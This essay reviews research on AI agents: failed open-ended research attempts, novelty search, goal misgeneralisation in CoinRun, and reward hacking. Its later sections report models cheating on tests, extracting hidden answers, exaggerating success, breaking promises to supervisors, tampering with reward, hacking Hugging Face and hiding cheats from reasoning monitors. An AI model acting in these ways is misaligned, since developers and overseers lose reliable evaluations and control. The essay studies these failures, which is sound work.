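Research often lacks the tests that software has for the core of the job, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data reaching a type of model that works on tables.

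The original papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for experiments. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got 2, a reject, and the data paper got 1, a strong reject.

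The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for a bug in the harness and other logistics. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

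The agents responded poorly to disappointing results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent tried six approaches on small, artificial data sets, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the work, called that inference "a huge leap".

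The agents did have a kind of score, because a second copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing how the agent had produced it. In 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again while there was time.

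Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could use them as a reward and progress might be fast. They can't tell whether these reviewers are reliable, because both papers under review were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The distinction matters for training because GRPO gets no training signal from a judge that gives every attempt the same score.

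Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. But they reran the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw much the same failures, and they published the reviews so that others could check them.

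A fairer complaint is that the original research took months, so the results don't show how well a good researcher would have done in six days. They also don't cover the newest models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, so these failures may not be permanent. In August 2026, though, agents could do nearly all of the measurable work on a research project but still couldn't do the project as a whole.

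Expert judgement is imperfect too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Clear failures like these two are easy to recognise, but a reward based on expert opinion would be very noisy for borderline work, where a researcher most needs guidance.

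### When aiming at the goal gets in the way

In all of these tests, someone could at least state the agent's goal. Some researchers think that for the most ambitious goals, even a correct statement is a bad guide.

Suppose a robot has to find the exit of a maze, and its designers score it by its distance from the exit when time runs out. The exit is 2 metres away, behind a wall, and the route around the wall first leads 10 metres in the other direction. A robot that pushes against the wall scores better than one that has gone halfway round. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call this *deception*. They first made the argument in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), where they linked it to natural evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of creature without aiming at any of them.

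Lehman and Stanley's alternative is *novelty search*, an evolutionary algorithm. Such a program tries out many candidate robots, keeps some, makes slightly altered copies and repeats. An ordinary version keeps the robots that come closest to the goal, while novelty search keeps those that behave least like earlier ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared the two on navigating mazes and on teaching a two-legged figure to walk. Novelty search did significantly better on both, although it ignored the objective.

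To measure novelty, the program keeps an archive of past behaviours. *NOVELEAT*, a student project that combines novelty with an ordinary objective, gives the formula:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μ_k are the k most similar behaviours in the archive, and "dist" measures how different two behaviours are. In the maze, the designers might describe a behaviour by where the robot ends up. Suppose k is 3 and three earlier robots got stuck at the wall. A new robot that finishes 0, 1 and 1 metres from them has a novelty of 0.67. One that finishes 6, 7 and 8 metres away has a novelty of 7, so the program keeps that one, even though it is further from the exit. As more robots get stuck at the wall, the novelty score for getting stuck there falls, and the search spreads out until a robot gets round the wall.

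Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, explains why this problem might be common. An objective works as a guide only if the *stepping stones*, the intermediate results on the way to it, look more and more like the final result, and often they don't. Woolley demonstrates this with images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. Its users have produced many interesting pictures that nobody planned. Researchers can set one of those pictures as the target for the same algorithm. If the search fails, the reason can't be that the algorithm is unable to draw the picture, because it has already drawn it once.

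*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by two properties, *novelty* and *learnability*. Roughly, a system is open-ended for an observer if its products keep surprising that observer and studying earlier products helps the observer make sense of later ones. The history of mathematics meets both conditions, at least for a mathematician. A clock fails the first because it soon stops being surprising, and a screen of random static fails the second because studying it teaches the observer nothing.

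This definition describes a system that keeps producing new things, whereas an open-ended goal is one with no complete test of success. A system pursuing such a goal often fits the definition too, but an agent could make one kitchen pleasant to cook in without producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended in their sense, and that researchers now have what they need to build such a system.

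### Whether novelty can be the reward

One reply is that novelty search also seems to maximise a single, simple signal, since a designer can make the novelty score ρ the reward.

This is formally correct. The reward for reaching a given corner is high the first time and low the tenth, so it isn't a Markov reward, but a designer can make it one by including the archive in the state. The result also slightly supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because a robot rewarded only for being different learned to get through mazes, much as the pebble collector is supposed to learn engineering.

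A reward can also express the goal in the maze. If the reward is for reaching the exit, the best possible robot would still go round the wall. The difficulty is getting a learner to that point, so the maze results count against the assumption that an agent can in practice get close to the maximum reward, which was already the weakest part of the argument. A reinforcement learner that had reached the exit a few times could also learn to predict that the long way round leads to reward, but finding the way the first time calls for something like novelty.

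The reply is weaker for goals that nobody has discovered yet. A maze has a limited number of places to end up, so a search that keeps trying new ones will eventually reach the exit, and a person can easily check whether a robot has arrived. But if a program describes each behaviour by 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible behaviours, or about 10³⁰, and nearly all of them are useless. A robot could, for example, keep stacking pebbles in new arrangements without running out.

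Designers can narrow this down by choosing what "dist" compares. If it compares finishing positions, the robot explores the maze, and if it compares wheel speeds, the robot learns to wobble in new ways. But choosing what to compare means deciding which differences matter, which is much of what the designers hoped the agent would discover. Requiring novelty to be learnable rules out random static, but it still allows an endless series of card games that have sensible rules and that nobody wants to play.

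Something therefore has to judge whether a novelty is worth having. People could do that, or a learned evaluator could, and its output would again be a single number. But the evaluator would learn from what people have valued so far, so it might reject a stepping stone that doesn't look valuable yet. Lehman and Stanley set out to avoid that mistake.

Both camps use evolution as an example. Silver and his co-authors describe it as maximising reproductive success, while Stanley and his students describe it as a process with no final objective. Both descriptions are accurate, because every surviving creature has ancestors who reproduced, but eyes and wings were never part of that criterion. So one criterion can drive an open-ended process. It doesn't follow that someone who wants a particular result, such as a cure for a disease, can get it by choosing a criterion that broad.

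### What a list of tasks can establish

Suppose an agent wins all 55 games in a private set, and those games are a fair sample of what the same designers would produce next. If the agent's true success rate were below about 94.7%, its chance of winning them all would be less than 5%, since 0.947⁵⁵ is about 0.05. If it won all of 1,000 games, that threshold would rise to about 99.7%. A long list of tasks therefore supports a precise prediction about the next task from the same source.

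The calculation depends on the tested games being a "fair sample" of the tasks that follow. If the next task is one of Nguyen's research questions, the game results can't be used to estimate the chance of success, whether there are 55 games or 1,000. Testing more games makes the estimate more precise, but only for goals of the same kind.

Variety is a better reason for optimism than length. An agent can't easily memorise a million different tasks, so success on them suggests that it has learned something more general, and XLand's agents did carry their skills over to held-out games. But every task on an automatically scored list is there because somebody found a way to score it. METR could use only software tasks that came with tests, and it warns that such tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. Adding another thousand tasks in the same way would still leave out the goals that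 a program can't check.

Failing a task on a list can disprove the claim that an agent can do anything, but the result also depends on how the test is set up. Somebody who saw only Astra's score of 62.7% might have concluded that it couldn't work out the rules of a third of the games, but better memory was enough to fix nearly all of the shortfall.

To test agents on goals that have no score, someone has to sample such goals and pay experts to judge the results. A modest number of these judgements can then show how closely an automatic score matches expert opinion. In METR's study, maintainers judged about half of the patches that passed the tests to be acceptable. That rate applies to three Python projects and to models from 2024 and 2025, and someone would have to measure it again for anything else.

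## Cases where trained behaviour departed from the intended goal

Even when a program can check a task perfectly, the score measures only how well an agent did, not what it was aiming at. Suppose the cleaning robot trains in a single kitchen, where it earns a point whenever the counter is clean, and the counter is the only white surface. After a year of perfect scores, the robot might be aiming for clean counters or for clean white surfaces, because both would have earned the same points. If it then moves to a kitchen with a black counter and a white table, and wipes the table instead of the counter, the owner learns that it was aiming for clean white surfaces.

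Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent gets a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) mentions an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the human observer. The claw scored well because its reward was faulty, whereas the robot that wipes the table scores badly on a good reward.

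### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

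The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In every training level, moving right had earned the same 10 points as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

A raw score can hide the fact that an agent hasn't learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since any agent that runs through a level will hit many coins by accident. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small lead may just reflect more skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

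Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and doing it in more helped further. At 2%, agents that seek the coin earn only slightly more reward than equally skilled agents that ignore it. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident half the time when the coin has been moved. That agent misses the coin in 1% of all levels, so it averages 9.9 points, while the agent that seeks the coin averages 10.

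Training doesn't have to cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But the variety needed differs between games. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. As they gradually widened the area where the cheese could appear, the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

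Designers also have to guess which features to vary independently during training. CoinRun's levels varied in layout, but this didn't teach the agent to pursue the coin, because the coin stayed in the same place. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

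In another test, researchers examined what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But its critic, the part that forecasts the return, gave the highest forecasts for positions right at the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to the forecasts. One reward had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin within one agent, moving right in its behaviour and being at the wall in its forecasts.

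The case closest to a rich environment is a game of keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The reward-is-enough hypothesis relies on agents learning whatever helps them earn a reward, and here the agent had come to pursue a helpful step for its own sake.

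### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent does not necessarily want its reward, even with a mistaken idea of where the reward comes from.

In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what led up to it, such as noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. The robot was dealing with rubbish and not thinking about the button, so training strengthens its habits around rubbish. If it later learns what the button does, nothing in its training will have made pressing it attractive. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually make the robot care about the button.

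GRPO, the method DeepSeek uses for language models, fits this description well because it uses the scores only to adjust token probabilities. The model doesn't need the scores as input.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns its reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim to maximise it.

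This is a good argument that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but a much weaker one that it's unlikely. The best replies concern the kind of agent and the kind of training.

Some agents are built to pursue a score. The idealised planner in Conjecture's essay searches simulated futures for the one with the highest value, so its value function is its goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning.

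Turner himself raises the objection that matters most for generalist agents. Training on mazes and sonnets strengthens separate habits for each, but a habit of working out what scores well could help with both. With thousands of scored tasks, that habit would get far more practice than any skill useful in only one. Turner correctly points out that the training still favours agents that simply do the tasks, but this doesn't make either possibility more likely than the other.

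Language models also differ from the robot because they learn about rewards and AI training from text before they receive any reward, so training can strengthen an idea that is already there. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, agrees that agents aren't reward-seekers by definition but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice. He cites Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on software tests.

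The reward function alone doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might come to pursue pebbles, the beaches where it finds them, or the counter that records its total. This leaves the reward-is-enough hypothesis mostly intact, since that hypothesis concerns abilities. But it counts against the broader idea that designers only have to specify how good each state is for the trained agent to adopt that as its goal.

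### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader to distinguish models that try to satisfy it from models that pursue their developers' goals. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote synthetic documents that presented invented facts as true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and users like ordinary loops. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

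grader gap = (share of comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second).

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the model sides with users, the gap is negative. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. In the blog version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that the swap also guards against the more mundane possibility that documents about comprehensions just bring comprehensions to mind.

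Researchers applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The average grader gap rose as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other.

They also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

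| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the model was already dishonest without them. The documents' effect shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well.

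OpenAI didn't release these versions, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The measure also doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without having the reward signal itself as its goal, or as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count all of these cases as reward-seeking. Still, their method provides better evidence than a model's written reasoning, which often doesn't match what the model does next.

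Their results also suggest a limit to the CoinRun remedy. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it, so going right was no longer rewarded. More varied tasks can eliminate other substitute goals, but not the goal of satisfying the grader, because an agent that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will do well on every new task the designers add.

### Cheating on tests

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

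| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The middle interval is very wide because leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate.

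Rogero cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, in about 80% of its attempts. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known fix instead of working one out. The research group Transluce found that agents in real coding sessions frequently exaggerated their success and evaded monitoring, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks. According to Rogero, the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

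These reports show that the problem occurs in leading models. They don't establish how common it is in general, because the figures of 80%, 63% and 2% measure different behaviours on different tasks, and researchers tend to look where they expect to find cheating. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark for cheating, found the same pattern except for Claude models. On SpecBench, another benchmark for cheating, more capable models cheated less.

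### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic studied what happens to the rest of a model's behaviour when it learns to cheat in training. The UK AI Security Institute later repeated the work with open models, and Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the original design:

1. Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents.
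2. It trained the model with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own programming environments, in which those cheats worked.
3. Once the model had learned to cheat, Anthropic tested it on unrelated situations.

The model's behaviour got worse well beyond programming. Rogero reports large increases in deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

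The replication by Golechha and colleagues gave less clear results. They trained four open models, and all four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also told them not to use them. Their misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. One of the worst models, a version of Olmo with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but its rate was 65% on a test about framing a colleague and averaged about 2.4% on the other five.

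In two of the four models, the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, something Anthropic had not seen. Some of the final misbehaviour may therefore come from training on text about cheating rather than from rewards for it. The open models were also smaller and weaker than Anthropic's, so the replication doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that the effect depends on details nobody has yet identified.

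In a later, larger experiment at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model took seriously harmful actions to raise its score, including unauthorised attacks, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The version from before this training never carried out the attacks.

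The trained model appeared to behave well when there was no obvious grader or when it could not gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task or that it sabotaged research, as the 2025 model had. The trained model is still much closer to an agent pursuing its score than Turner's robot is. Producing it required deliberately flawed environments, though Anthropic considers them a plausible stand-in for a training run without its usual precautions.

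### What reduces the problem

Rogero finds general agreement that tests which are harder to exploit lead to less cheating, and the clean record of Anthropic's starting model supports this. But designers can only close loopholes they know about. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get round the block.

Asking a model not to cheat has had less effect. In 2025, METR tried several instructions on a task where a model cheated 80% of the time. The rate stayed at 80% with "Please do not cheat" and was 70% with "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time. These percentages are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and a 10-point difference would then be two attempts.

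Anthropic had more success in its 2025 study with the reverse approach, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this environment. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces breaking them. This limits the spread to other behaviour more than the cheating itself. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, that later work has found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other measures.

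Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, where it often mentions the cheat openly. But if developers add the monitor's judgement to the reward, the model can learn to keep cheating while leaving it out of its written reasoning.
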